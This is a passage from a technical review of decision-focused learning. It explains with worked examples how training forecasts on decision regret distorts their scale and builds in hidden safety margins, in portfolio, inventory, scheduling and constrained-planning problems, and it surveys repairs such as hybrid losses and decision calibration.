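If all the forecasts are ten times too large, the solver maximizes

10μ·w − λ w·Σw = 10 [μ·w − (λ/10) w·Σw].

The factor in front doesn't change which portfolio is chosen, so the inflated forecasts have the same effect as dividing risk aversion by ten. For the two funds, the result depends on λ as follows.

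| λ | Best share of A | Share of A with forecasts ten times too large | Regret, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 56% | 100% | 6.1 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 75% | 4.1 |

A client who becomes more cautious and moves from λ = 1 to λ = 4 gets the same portfolio. At λ = 10, the client gets the portfolio that was right for λ = 1. Shifting every forecast by the same amount does no harm at any λ if the investor must be fully invested, but it does harm if the investor can keep part of the money in cash at a known interest rate.

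Lee, Tae and Lee trained separate predictors for each λ, so their experiments do not measure this kind of reuse. Uniform inflation must have this effect mathematically, but a real regret-trained predictor's errors are not uniform, so how much it would lose is unknown.

The 2025 version calls the biases "features, not flaws". That description is reasonable for an investor who keeps the same objective and never looks at the forecasts, since regret in the first version fell at every λ. But Sharpe ratios in the later version often peaked before α reached 1, so the investor may not need forecasts trained on regret alone.

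The forecasts mislead anyone who reads them as expected returns. They are too high for the stocks in the portfolio, so a fund manager who multiplies them by the weights will overestimate what the fund will earn. An analyst looking for stocks to sell short would start with the lowest forecasts, which are too low because the training portfolios could only leave out bad stocks. A client who changes λ relies on the size of return relative to risk, which training at a corner does not preserve.

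### Portfolio studies from 2026

Wang and Hasuike also found inflated forecasts when they trained a linear predictor with Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO+ loss on the Dow stocks and on two sets of exchange-traded funds. They rebalanced the portfolios every month from 2020 to 2026, with a 0.5% trading cost. In a representative run at λ = 20, the SPO+ forecasts varied far more than the actual returns or the forecasts of a predictor trained on squared error. Wang and Hasuike call the SPO+ forecasts "decision-inducing scores rather than calibrated predictions".

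On the Dow stocks, the portfolios turned over about 95% of their value each month, whether λ was 0.1 or 50. Wang and Hasuike link this turnover to the inflated forecasts. But portfolios built with the predictor trained on squared error turned over 93% to 94% on the same stocks, so most of the trading can't be due to training on decisions. A baseline portfolio that used historical average returns turned over 22% at λ = 0.1.

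They also tried to repair the forecasts after training. Clipping every forecast to between −10% and +10% a month cut turnover on the Dow stocks to 59% at λ = 0.1. Rescaling the forecasts so that the lowest was −10% and the highest +10% left it at 96%. The paper attributes the difference to the ranking, which rescaling preserves. Clipping can give several stocks the same forecast of 10%, so the choice between them depends on risk and trading costs. Rescaling also imposes a 20-point spread every month, even when the real differences are small, so it doesn't restore a realistic scale.

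Moving the portfolio only a tenth of the way towards the solver's answer each month brought a larger improvement. At λ = 0.1, this raised the Sharpe ratio on the Dow stocks from −0.01 to 0.64. The portfolios started with equal weights and changed slowly, so some of the gain may come from diversification. The study did not apply the same rule to the forecasts trained on squared error.

Without these repairs, decision-focused training did not consistently outperform training on squared error. Its Sharpe ratio was higher at all five values of λ on one set of funds, at none on the other, and only at λ = 50 on the Dow stocks.

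An earlier paper by Wang and Hasuike, *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026), is more favourable to SPO+. They tested US funds from 2016 to 2024 and reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.785 for SPO+ after fees, compared with 0.659 for training on squared error. In that comparison, the solver maximized predicted return with no risk term, and they note that such portfolios could put most of the money into a single asset. Two of the four other SPO+ variants did worse than training on squared error. One of these, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.550, penalized large positions, so spreading the money more widely did not help here.

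Nosaka, Ikeda and Takano (2026) show the importance of the constraints more clearly in *Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation*. Their method keeps both the budget and the ban on short selling during training. They compared it with several others on eight country funds and nine US sector funds, with a test period from 2016 to 2025.

| Method | Sharpe ratio, country funds | Sharpe ratio, sector funds |
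|---|---|---|
| Nosaka and colleagues' method | 1.101 | 1.136 |
| Gradient training on regret with both constraints | 0.984 | 0.934 |
| SPO+ | 0.633 | 0.809 |
| Regret training that allows short selling | 0.634 | 0.426 |
| Least-squares forecasts | 0.785 | 0.630 |
| Holding an S&P 500 fund | 1.042 | 1.042 |

Butler and Kwon's exact solution, which allowed short selling in training, did worse than least squares on both sets of funds when the investor could not sell short. The two methods that trained on regret with both constraints did better than least squares. An unbiased forecast is therefore not necessarily the best one for a constrained investor, which supports part of the "features" claim. However, only the new method beat an S&P 500 fund.

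Nosaka and colleagues also penalize the distance between the predictor's coefficients and those of a simpler reference model, such as least squares. With this penalty, the portfolios grew faster over most of the test period. The penalty might also keep the forecasts at a realistic size, but the researchers report no forecast errors and use a single level of risk aversion throughout.

Developers who judge covariance estimates by the resulting decisions similarly miss some errors. Fonseca (2026), in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*, analyses an investor who ignores expected returns and looks for the fully invested portfolio with the lowest variance. For 30 stocks, the error in the covariance matrix has 900 entries, but when the errors are small, only 29 combinations of those entries affect the portfolio. Doubling the whole matrix has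 no effect. In a mean-variance problem, doubling the matrix would have the same effect as doubling λ, and the investor would hold a more cautious portfolio than intended.

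## Demand forecasts that turn into safety margins

Many different route costs or return forecasts lead to the same decision, so training on regret does not fully determine their size. But when a shop orders exactly the number of units its predictor outputs, every change in the prediction changes the order, so only one output minimizes expected regret. That output usually differs from expected demand, and anyone who knows the costs and the distribution of demand can calculate it.

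Suppose that each unit a customer wants and can't buy costs the shop 4, and each unit left over at closing time costs 1. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many will sell. If demand is D and the shop orders q units,

cost = 4·max(D − q, 0) + max(q − D, 0).

An order that exactly matches demand costs nothing, so this cost is also the regret.

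### The best forecast is a percentile

Adding one unit to an order of q saves 4 if demand exceeds q and costs 1 if it doesn't, so the shop should keep adding units while 4·P(D > q) is greater than P(D ≤ q). The two are equal when P(D ≤ q) = 4/5, so the best order is the 80th percentile of demand, which is enough on four days out of five. In general, if a unit short costs c_u and a unit over costs c_o, the shop should cover demand with probability c_u/(c_u + c_o), which is called the critical fractile.

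If demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, its 80th percentile is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117. Ordering 117 costs 28.0 a day on average, compared with 39.9 for ordering 100. A predictor trained on regret therefore learns to output about 117, which is the mean demand plus a safety margin of 17 units, even if the developer labels the output "demand".

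This number is more meaningful than forecast B's 5 minutes for the river road. It is a correct 80th percentile, because demand stays at or below it on 80% of days. But a manager who mistakes it for expected demand and adds up a year of forecasts to plan the budget will overestimate the year's demand by 17%.

### A change in the costs

If customers become willing to accept a substitute, a unit short might cost only 1, the same as a unit left over. The best order is then the median, which for this distribution is also the mean of 100. Ordering the old forecast of 117 leaves an average of 19.1 units over and 2.2 short per day, at a cost of 21.3. Ordering 100 leaves 8.0 over and 8.0 short, at a cost of 16.0, so using the old forecast costs a third more. A hospital that gives side effects more weight similarly changes its objective, but for a sequence of decisions.

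The shop could undo a known scaling error by dividing, but it can't remove the safety margin using the forecast alone. Subtracting 17 works only on days when the standard deviation of demand is 20. On another day, demand might have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 8, which also puts the 80th percentile at about 117. The predictor gives the same output on both days, but the best orders under the new costs are 100 and 110. Training used the spread of demand to set the margin, but the predictor doesn't output the spread.

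The shop might recover the spread by checking its records for how far demand fell below the forecast on similar days. But many shops record only sales, a problem studied in *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026). When the shelf is empty, nobody knows how many more units customers would have bought. A shop that always orders the 80th percentile sells out on one day in five. It can still work out the median from its sales records, because the median lies below the order, but not the 95th percentile, which it would need if each unit short cost 19.

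### Predicting the whole distribution

A predictor can instead output a probability for every level of demand and let the solver choose the percentile. The costs then affect only the solver's choice, which changes from 117 to 100 when the costs change, without retraining the predictor.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that a forecaster who must give a single number needs to know in advance either the error measure or the quantity wanted, such as the mean or a given percentile. This applies to two-stage training too, since squared error favours the mean and absolute error the median. In the paper's simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who knows the exact distribution should report 0.455 times the mean to minimize absolute error, but 2.366 times the mean to minimize the error relative to the forecast.

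For a single product, knowing the right percentile of demand leads to as good an order as knowing the whole distribution. When several products or customers share resources, sometimes no single list of demand numbers leads the solver to the best decision. Er and Liu (2025) give examples of this in *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* and derive conditions under which such a list does exist.

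A predictive distribution still has to be accurate. *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017) tested this on an artificial inventory problem. When a linear probability model could represent the true distribution, fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood gave the lowest costs. When the true pattern was nonlinear, maximum likelihood did very poorly, and training the linear model to minimize the cost of the orders did much better.

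### Scheduling electricity in 2017

Donti and colleagues also used more than eight years of data from a real power grid, where an operator has to schedule generation for each of the next 24 hours. Their objective penalized each unit of shortage by 50 and each unit of excess by 0.5. It also included half the squared gap between generation and demand, and they limited how much generation could change from one hour to the next. With the two per-unit penalties alone, the best schedule would be at the 99th percentile of demand.

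A neural network predicted the mean demand for each hour from the previous day's demand, the weather and the calendar. The researchers assumed a normal distribution around that mean, with a constant variance taken from past errors. The solver minimized the expected cost under this distribution, so it added a safety margin no matter how they had trained the network.

They compared three training methods over ten runs, with seven years of data for training and the following 1.75 years for testing:

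| Training method | Forecast error | Scheduling cost (squared error = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | lowest | 100 |
| Squared error, with more weight on costly cases | higher | about 67 |
| Scheduling cost | higher | 61 |

The network trained on scheduling cost reduced that cost by 38.6% relative to the network trained on squared error, and by 8.6% relative to the weighted version. These figures imply that the weighted version's cost was about 67% of the squared-error network's. Reweighting therefore achieved most of the reduction on average, although its results varied widely between runs.

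The solver already knew the costs, so training on them served a different purpose than in the shop example. The researchers knew that real demand was not normally distributed and that its spread was not constant, and training could shift the predicted mean to compensate. Suppose the shop's solver always assumes a standard deviation of 20, but on Saturdays it is really 40. With the original costs of 4 and 1, the best "mean" to predict for Saturdays is 117, though the true mean is 100. If the costs then became equal, the solver would order 117, when the best order would be 100. Training a predictive distribution on the decision can therefore build a hidden margin into it too. The published results cover one representative set of costs, so they don't show how much a change in costs would have worsened the decisions.

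In another experiment, the network predicted electricity prices for a battery operator whose expected cost depended only on the mean price. Training on cost did better on average at all four settings, by 2% to 102%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Later researchers used the generator task as a benchmark. For example, *End-to-End Stochastic Optimization with Energy-Based Model* (2022) uses it to compare a new method with two-stage and decision-focused training.

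### Predictions inside constraints

As Liu shows, the shop's problem can also be written with a constraint that sales cannot exceed either stock or demand. If a unit costs 1 to buy and a lost sale costs 5, the best order is at the (5 − 1)/5 quantile, again the 80th percentile. The mean, which is enough for choosing a route, is the wrong number to put into this constraint.

The shop can always carry out its order, whatever the demand. Other plans can become impossible when a prediction in a constraint is wrong. If a delivery company underestimates its customers' demands, a van runs out of goods before the last stop. If it overestimates them, the plan is still feasible but uses more vans than it needs.

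Scale matters more in a constraint than in a route cost. If a predictor multiplies every item's weight by ten and the van's capacity is known, hardly any items appear to fit. The factor cancels only if the predictor also predicts the capacity and multiplies it by ten.

Ordinary regret doesn't cover a plan that nobody can carry out. *Predict+Optimize for Packing and Covering LPs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (2022) therefore introduced post-hoc regret, which assumes that someone repairs the plan once the true numbers are known:

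post-hoc regret = cost of the repaired plan + penalty for the repair − cost of the best plan.

*Branch & Learn with Post-hoc Correction for Predict+Optimize* (2023) notes that when only the objective is uncertain, no repair is needed and this measure equals the ordinary regret.

In the 2022 method, the developer writes a repair rule for each application. *Two-Stage Predict+Optimize for Mixed Integer Linear Programs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (Hu, Lee and Lee, 2023) replaces the rule with a second optimization, which finds the best new plan under the true numbers, counting a penalty for every change to the old one. The two stages are planning and repair, and are unrelated to two-stage training. In the paper's example, a shop orders stock two weeks before delivery, when it can only predict how much storage space will be free. The night before delivery, it knows the space and can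 drop or add items for a surcharge.

### How a repair rule moves the forecast

As an invented example, suppose the shop's free space is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and the shop orders enough to fill the predicted space. If dropping a unit late costs 4 and adding one costs 1, the prediction that minimizes the expected surcharge is the 20th percentile, about 83 units. These surcharges create a safety margin of about 17 units below the mean, because predicting too much space costs more than predicting too little.

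Suppose the wholesaler then stops accepting late additions. Each unit of unused space now costs the shop its whole profit on a unit, say 6, so the best prediction rises to the 60th percentile, about 105, even though the distribution of free space hasn't changed. If the shop kept ordering 83, it would lose about 123 per delivery on average, compared with 77 if it ordered 105. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (Zheng, de Nijs and Lam, 2026) therefore treats the repair rule as part of the problem specification.

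Hu and colleagues measured the effect of different penalties on a brass factory. The factory buys ore from ten suppliers and needs fixed amounts of copper and zinc at the lowest cost, but has to predict each ore's metal content. The researchers trained a new network for each penalty level and compared it with five ordinary predictors trained without the penalty.

| Penalty factor | Post-hoc regret, trained with the penalty | Post-hoc regret, best ordinary predictor | Reduction |
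|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43.9 | 60.8 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 65.7 | 70.9 | 7% |
| 1 | 88.8 | 91.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 123.9 | 130.7 | 5% |
| 4 | 161.9 | 205.8 | 21% |
| 8 | 194.1 | 356.0 | 45% |

The advantage nearly disappears at a factor of 1 and grows as the factor moves away from 1 in either direction. A titanium alloy shows a similar pattern. The newsvendor argument would explain this if buying ore late costs about as much as buying too much when the factor is near 1. Ordinary forecasts would then be roughly right near 1, too cautious for small penalties and not cautious enough for large ones. The paper doesn't report which way the forecasts moved, so this explanation is an inference.

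In a nurse-scheduling task, the predictor estimated the number of patients on each shift. The patient numbers came from an unrelated scheduling dataset. At a penalty factor of 0.25, an ordinary network did almost as well as the penalty-trained one, with a regret of 4.27 against 3.94. At a factor of 8, its regret was 124.54, against 46.72 for the penalty-trained network. In both tasks, each penalty-trained network was tested only with the penalty it was trained for, so how much worse it would do under another penalty has not been measured.

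### Feasible plans or good plans

Sometimes nobody can repair the plan. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, train for this case with two losses. Write gᵢ(x, ρ) for the amount by which plan x exceeds limit i when the true or predicted numbers are ρ, so that the plan is feasible if every gᵢ is zero or less. Let ρ̂ be the predictions, x̂ the plan they lead to, x* the truly best plan and m a small margin. Apart from some smoothing, the losses are

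- infeasibility loss: the sum of max(0, m − gᵢ(x̂, ρ̂)) over the limits that x̂ really breaks;
- optimality loss: the sum of max(0, m + gᵢ(x*, ρ̂)) over all limits.

The infeasibility loss tightens the predicted limits until they rule out the plan that failed, while the optimality loss loosens them until they allow the best plan. The developer minimizes α times the infeasibility loss plus 1 − α times the optimality loss. At α = 1, only the infeasibility loss counts, so the predictor could output a knapsack capacity so small that the solver packs nothing, which is always feasible.

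The researchers tested the method on knapsacks with 50 items and three capacity limits, and on the brass problem. Each table cell gives the share of infeasible plans, then the average regret of the feasible ones as a percentage of the best value.

| Predicted quantity | Squared error | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item weights | 34%, 6% | 95%, 2% | 13%, 8% | 7%, 13% |
| Knapsack capacities | 59%, 17% | 79%, 12% | 5%, 39% | 4%, 43% |
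| Metal content of ores | 53%, 17% | 79%, 8% | 47%, 27% | 17%, 49% |

Raising α makes more plans feasible but makes the feasible ones worse. No value of α in the experiments did significantly better than squared error on both measures, so the method lets the user adjust the tradeoff but doesn't remove it. The low regrets at α = 0.2 can be misleading, because they leave out most of the plans. Two competing methods had zero regret when predicting item weights, but more than 99% of their plans were infeasible.

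Mandi and colleagues also trained Hu and colleagues' method with a very high repair penalty, as its developers recommend for plans that nobody can change. On the brass problem, almost none of the plans were infeasible in some runs, but about 99% were in others.

A high α has the same effect as a high shortage cost in the shop. To keep plans feasible, the predictor has to overestimate weights or underestimate capacities, so a warehouse that used the predicted weights to calculate postage would probably charge too much. But α sets the balance between two training losses and is not a price, so a company whose cost of failure doubles can't calculate its new α the way the shop calculates its percentile. It has to train and test several predictors again.

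If the company had a predictive distribution of the weights, it could limit the probability that a plan fails (a chance constraint) and adjust that limit in the solver. Liu warns that estimating a full distribution and optimizing over it can take too much computation.

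## Putting forecast error back into the training loss

A hybrid loss weights regret by α and squared error by 1 − α. In the portfolio study, which used this loss, squared error became very large only at α = 1.

A small error term can be enough, as the example of two roads that take 30 and 40 minutes shows. The predictions (3, 4), (300, 400), (−7, 3) and (30, 40) all have zero regret, but only (30, 40) also has zero error, so it alone minimizes the combined loss, however small the error term's weight. Multiplying or shifting these outputs now raises the loss. When travel times are noisy, their true averages minimize both expected regret and expected squared error, as long as the objective is linear. With enough data and a flexible enough predictor, every α below 1 therefore leads to the same outputs.

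The weight on the error term still affects how quickly training converges. Suppose a developer adjusts the predicted times directly by gradient descent, with a step size of 0.01. When the error term has full weight, an error that doesn't affect regret halves in about 34 steps. With a weight of 0.01, halving takes about 3,500 steps, so a developer who stops early may still get badly scaled outputs.

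The effect of a given α also depends on the unit of time, because regret is in minutes and squared error is in minutes squared. Switching to seconds multiplies regret by 60 and squared error by 3,600, so at the same α the error term has 60 times as much influence relative to regret.

### When accuracy and decision quality conflict

Forecast accuracy and decision quality conflict when the predictor is too simple. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests this on the task of choosing the most useful of 50 resources. Each resource has a feature x and a true utility of 10x³ − 6.5x, but the predictor must be a straight line. In the version in *Leaving the Nest* (Shah, Wilder and colleagues, 2023), x runs from −1 to 1. The least-squares line over this range has a slope of −0.5, so it ranks the resource closest to x = −1 first, where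 utility is lowest.

A line with a slope just above zero would pick the resource closest to x = 1, where utility is highest. Its mean squared error is about 4% higher, so a hybrid loss with just 2% of the weight on regret would favour it. On the 2022 paper's scale, where random predictions score 0 and perfect ones score 1, training on squared error scored −0.95 and decision-focused training scored 0.83.

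The nearly flat line is still a poor forecast because it predicts a utility of about zero for every resource, while the true values range from −3.5 to 3.5. The error term keeps the outputs from drifting to an arbitrary scale, but a straight line can't fit a cubic curve.

Too little data can also create a conflict between forecast accuracy and decision quality. According to *Decision-aware training of spatiotemporal forecasting models to select a top K subset* (Heuton, Muench and colleagues, 2025), fitting for accuracy is reliable when the model can represent the truth and has enough data. With few observations, even a suitable model makes errors, so it again matters where those errors occur. But an error term also helps most when the dataset is small. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's example with 20 observations, regret barely constrained the two fitted lines, and an error term would have selected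 one pair.

For the shop that orders exactly what its predictor outputs, squared error is lowest at the mean demand of 100, while regret is lowest at the 80th percentile, about 117. Even unlimited data wouldn't remove this conflict. At α = 0.99, the hybrid loss is lowest at about 113, which is neither the mean nor the 80th percentile. A hybrid loss therefore makes the output easier to interpret only if predicting the true average also leads to the best decision.

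### Guiding the regret gradient with the error gradient

A fixed α is also hard to choose because the gradients of the two losses can differ greatly in size and direction. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradients while training a predictor for a small advertising problem, in which the task was to choose two of five websites. The error gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as the regret gradient. The angle between them was usually more than 90 degrees, so a small gradient step to reduce one loss usually increased the other.

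Suppose the error gradient is (100, 0) and the regret gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (99.4, 0.8), whose dot product with the regret gradient is −59. Since training moves against the gradient, a small step increases regret. If the loss instead weights regret by α and error by 1 − α, a small step reduces both only when α is between about 0.984 and 0.994. If the error gradient were ten times as long, the range would be about 0.9983 to 0.9994, so an α that works at one point in training can fail at another.

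Jeon and colleagues avoid this by first scaling both gradients to length 1. Adding the two directions gives (0.4, 0.8), which bisects the angle between them. Its dot product with each direction is 0.4, so a small step reduces both losses. They set the update's length to the geometric mean of the original gradient lengths, here √(100 × 1) = 10, which makes the update about (4.5, 8.9).

The full rule lets the influence of the error gradient decay:

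update = m · (s·u_error + u_regret) / ‖s·u_error + u_regret‖, with s = (1 + e^(t − c))^(−κ).

Here u_error and u_regret are the two directions, m is the geometric mean of the lengths, and t counts epochs (passes through the training data). With κ = 0, s is always 1 and the update bisects the angle. With κ = 1 and the paper's setting of c = 50, s is 0.993 at epoch 45, 0.5 at epoch 50 and 0.007 at epoch 55. After that, the predictor trains almost entirely on regret. The early epochs give it a sensible starting point, but later training doesn't keep its outputs near the true values. The decaying version can therefore make training more stable without making the final outputs accurate.

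Even with κ = 0, the rule doesn't fully determine the scale. If the regret gradient is zero, so is m, and training stops changing the predictor, however large its error. For the two roads, the predictor could stop at (300, 400), whereas a weighted sum would keep pulling it towards (30, 40). Jeon and colleagues prove that the κ = 0 version converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change reduces both losses at once, but any point with a zero regret gradient is Pareto-stationary. In practice, the regret gradient is rarely exactly zero, because it covers many trips and the training methods smooth the solver.

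The researchers tested the method on a knapsack problem with 48 items, the advertising problem, and a portfolio of 49 industries. The knapsack items had either equal or different weights. A harder version of the advertising problem added 500 random click rates unrelated to the task. The table shows average regret over ten runs, on a scale where 0 is the best decision and 1 a very poor one.

| Training method | Knapsack, equal weights | Knapsack, different weights | Advertising | Advertising, harder | Portfolio |
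|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.258 | 0.360 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Regret | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.163 | 0.387 | 0.517 |
| Best of five fixed weights | 0.063 | 0.219 | 0.168 | 0.338 | 0.509 |
| Bisector, κ = 0 | 0.066 | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.278 | 0.504 |
| Bisector with decay, κ = 1 | 0.068 | 0.204 | 0.100 | 0.288 | 0.504 |

On both knapsack problems, every fixed weight did better than squared error or regret alone. The evidence that the bisector beats a well-chosen fixed weight is weaker. On the knapsack with different weights, the two differ by less than 0.02, while the reported standard errors are above 0.1. The differences are larger on the advertising tasks, but the margins of error overlap there too.

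All the methods performed about equally well on the portfolio problem. The problem's only constraint was that the weights add up to 1, so by the gradient theorem of Lee, Jin and Lee, the regret gradient misses only errors that all the assets share.

Keeping the error gradient at full strength until the end of training barely increased regret, so a developer who also wants readable outputs has little reason to let it decay. The paper doesn't report forecast errors, so the accuracy of either version's outputs is unknown.

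### Losses centred on the true values

A developer can also build a loss that is lowest at the true values and let the decision determine only how steeply it rises around them. Shah, Wang and colleagues call these locally optimized decision losses. For each training example, they add random noise to the true numbers, run the solver on the noisy versions, and record how good the resulting decisions are. They then fit a simple function to these records, such as the weighted squared error

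Σ wᵢ(ĉᵢ − cᵢ)².

A large weight wᵢ means that error in the i-th predicted number matters for the decision. A quadratic version also includes products of errors, which capture cases where two errors cancel or reinforce each other. The predictor then trains on the fitted function without further calls to the solver.

On the advertising problem, the quadratic version scored 0.93, compared with 0.85 for decision-focused training and 0.48 for squared error. On the straight-line problem, plain weighted squared error failed with a score of −0.93, while a "directed" version that weights overestimates and underestimates differently scored 0.96.

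These losses determine the scale only if they penalize errors in every direction. The 2022 paper's quadratic version uses a low-rank weight matrix, which can leave some combinations of errors unpenalized. *Leaving the Nest* describes the same losses with a small minimum weight added in every direction, which works like the small error term in a hybrid loss.

When outcomes are noisy, centring the loss on each observed value doesn't guarantee the right average. In an example from *Leaving the Nest*, a resource should go to whichever of two people would benefit more. Person A's benefit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and person B's is always 0.55, so B should get it. The researchers fit a separate weight for each of the two outcomes, using 25 noisy predictions per outcome. The best prediction under a weighted squared error is

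average of (weight × outcome) / average weight,

which came to about 0.602 for A instead of 0.5. The predictor would then give the resource to A.

The paper fixes this by making the weight depend only on the features. Cases with the same features then have the same weight, which cancels in the formula and leaves the true average. Training can still concentrate on the contexts where errors do the most harm. The paper proves that, for linear objectives, this version leads to the best decisions with unlimited data and model capacity. The proof covers the symmetric weights, but if a directed loss penalizes underestimates three times as heavily as overestimates, the best prediction for A is 0.75, even when the weights depend only on the features.

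*Leaving the Nest* also replaces the noisy predictions with outputs collected from ordinary predictors at various stages of training. Adding noise to the true values of the cubic curve produces predictions that no straight line could make. On a harder version of the straight-line problem, the new method scored 0.69, compared with 0.24 for the best existing method. On the advertising problem, it built the loss in about 11 minutes, while the earlier method took almost three hours.

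*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) also starts from an ordinary error measure, but two of its three changes loosen the measure's link to the true values. The one-sided change ignores errors that favour the right decision. It penalizes only overestimates on roads in the best route and only underestimates on other roads. The scale-invariant change scales the predicted and true vectors to length 1 before comparing them. For true times of (30, 40), the losses are as follows.

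| Prediction | Mean squared error | One-sided | Scale-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 40) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 1,013 | 648 | 0 |
| (300, 400) | 101,250 | 36,450 | 0 |
| (20, 50) | 100 | 0 | 0.03 |
| (−7, 3) | 1,369 | 685 | 1.24 |

With both changes, the first four predictions all have zero loss. The third change multiplies each example's loss by an initial baseline predictor's ratio of regret to prediction error on that example. Because this ratio depends on the observed outcome, it can move the best prediction away from the average, as in the example with A and B.

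Schutte and colleagues tested the changes on a knapsack, the 5 × 5 grid and a tour of 20 stops. Scale invariance reduced regret the most, followed by the one-sided change. Both discard information about the true travel times. When built on absolute error, the combined loss performed about as well as SPO+ and needed at most one solver run per training example, which made it possible to train on tours of up to 1,000 stops. The method did poorly on large knapsacks of houses, where a single model predicted each price separately.

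### Requiring a minimum decision quality

Heuton and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a constraint. Their predictor estimates how many events, such as fatal overdoses or sightings of an endangered bird, will occur at each of many sites, but a health department or conservation group can act at only K sites. Decision quality is the number of events at the chosen sites divided by the number at the best K sites in hindsight.

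Training on this measure alone improves the choice of sites, but the researchers warn that the resulting forecasts have "questionable utility", because only the ranking matters. They therefore maximize the likelihood of the observed counts, subject to a minimum decision quality. If the most accurate model already meets the minimum, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise, the developer accepts just enough loss of likelihood to meet it. A minimum such as 70% of the best possible reach is also easier to explain to a health department than a value of α.

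The predictor outputs a probability distribution, which matters because average counts can lead to the wrong choice of sites. Suppose one wetland has one bird sighting every month, and another has 100 sightings in one month out of fifty and none in the others. The second has the higher average, 2 a month, but a group that can watch only one wetland would see, on average, about 98% of each month's highest possible count by choosing the first and about 2% by choosing the second. Heuton and colleagues use the predicted distribution to calculate each site's expected share of all events, then rank sites by that share, which would favor the first wetland.

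### Repairing the outputs after training

If a predictor already has distorted outputs, the developer can try to correct them with a straight line,

true value ≈ a · predicted value + b,

fitted to cases that the predictor was not trained on. If every output is ten times too large, the fit gives a = 0.1 and b = 0, and the outputs become minutes again. The repair doesn't change the choice between the two roads, as long as a is positive.

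A linear correction fails if the distortion varies with the context. Suppose two roads take 40 and 60 minutes on rainy mornings and 20 and 30 on dry ones, and the two kinds of morning are equally common. The predictor multiplies rainy times by 0.1 and dry times by 2, so it outputs (4, 6) and (40, 60), with zero regret on both. The line that best fits the actual times to these outputs has slope a = −0.45 and intercept b = 49.9. It turns the outputs into about (48, 47) for rainy mornings and (32, 23) for dry ones, so the driver now takes the slower road every day.

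Fitting separate lines for rainy and dry mornings would solve this problem, but the developer has to know which features the distortion depends on and have enough data for each context. If the distortion comes from potentials at junctions, each street also needs its own correction.

A more flexible curve cannot recover information that the outputs have lost. The shop's forecast is 117 on two kinds of day, which have mean demands of 100 and 110. If the two kinds are equally common, the best correction is 105, which is calibrated but 5 too high for one kind and 5 too low for the other.

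### Decision calibration

The repairs so far try to make forecasts accurate in general, but users may only need forecasts that work for their own decisions. Training a model for each user is one option, but the work grows with the number of users. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) trains forecasting models for wind power and frost protection on the cost of the resulting decisions, and notes that each decision-maker needs a separate model.

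Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, instead define a condition that one predictor can meet for a whole class of users. They consider outcomes that fall into one of several categories, such as skin diseases. A predictor p̂ is decision-calibrated for a class of loss functions if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

for every loss ℓ in the class and every rule δ that is optimal for some loss in the class with the same set of actions. Here X stands for the features, Y is the real outcome, and Ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. The left side is the average loss that a user would calculate by trusting the predictions, and the right side is what the user actually loses.

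This gives users two guarantees. They know their average loss in advance, and they can't reduce it by following a rule designed for another user in the class. The second guarantee, called "no regret", compares only different ways of using the same predictions, so it doesn't mean zero regret in the sense used so far. Both guarantees apply to averages over many cases, so a hospital can't promise them to an individual patient.

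For losses that are linear in the predicted quantities, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives a convenient form of the condition: the predictions must be right on average over all the cases in which they lead to the same action. For a driver, this covers all the trips on which the predicted times ĉ lead to a route w. On those trips, for any other route v,

average c·w = average ĉ·w ≤ average ĉ·v = average c·v.

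The equalities hold because the predictions are right on average, and the inequality holds because the solver chose w. The chosen route is therefore at least as fast, on average, as any fixed alternative.

The rainy and dry mornings show why the class of users matters. The predictor outputs (4, 6) on rainy mornings and (40, 60) on dry ones, and the driver takes the first road on both. The predictions average 22 minutes for the first road and 33 for the second, while the true averages are 30 and 45. Adding 8 minutes to each prediction for the first road and 12 to each for the second gives (12, 18) and (48, 72), which are decision-calibrated for this driver. But a second traveller can also take a train that needs 25 minutes. With these predictions, the second traveller drives on rainy mornings, losing 15 minutes, and takes the train on dry ones, losing 5.

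If the developer adds the second traveller to the class, the predictions must also be right on average over the mornings when this traveller drives, and over the mornings when the traveller takes the train. In this example, the traveller's choice separates rainy from dry mornings, and one more correction gives the true times, (40, 60) and (20, 30).

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm automates these corrections. It finds the decision rule with the largest average errors, corrects the predictions separately for each action under that rule, and repeats until no rule has errors above a tolerance ε. For users choosing among K actions, the number of rounds is at most proportional to K/ε². The data required grows polynomially with K, the number of categories and 1/ε, and the corrections do not increase squared error, apart from sampling error. Calibrating for every possible user generally requires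 data that grows exponentially with the number of categories.

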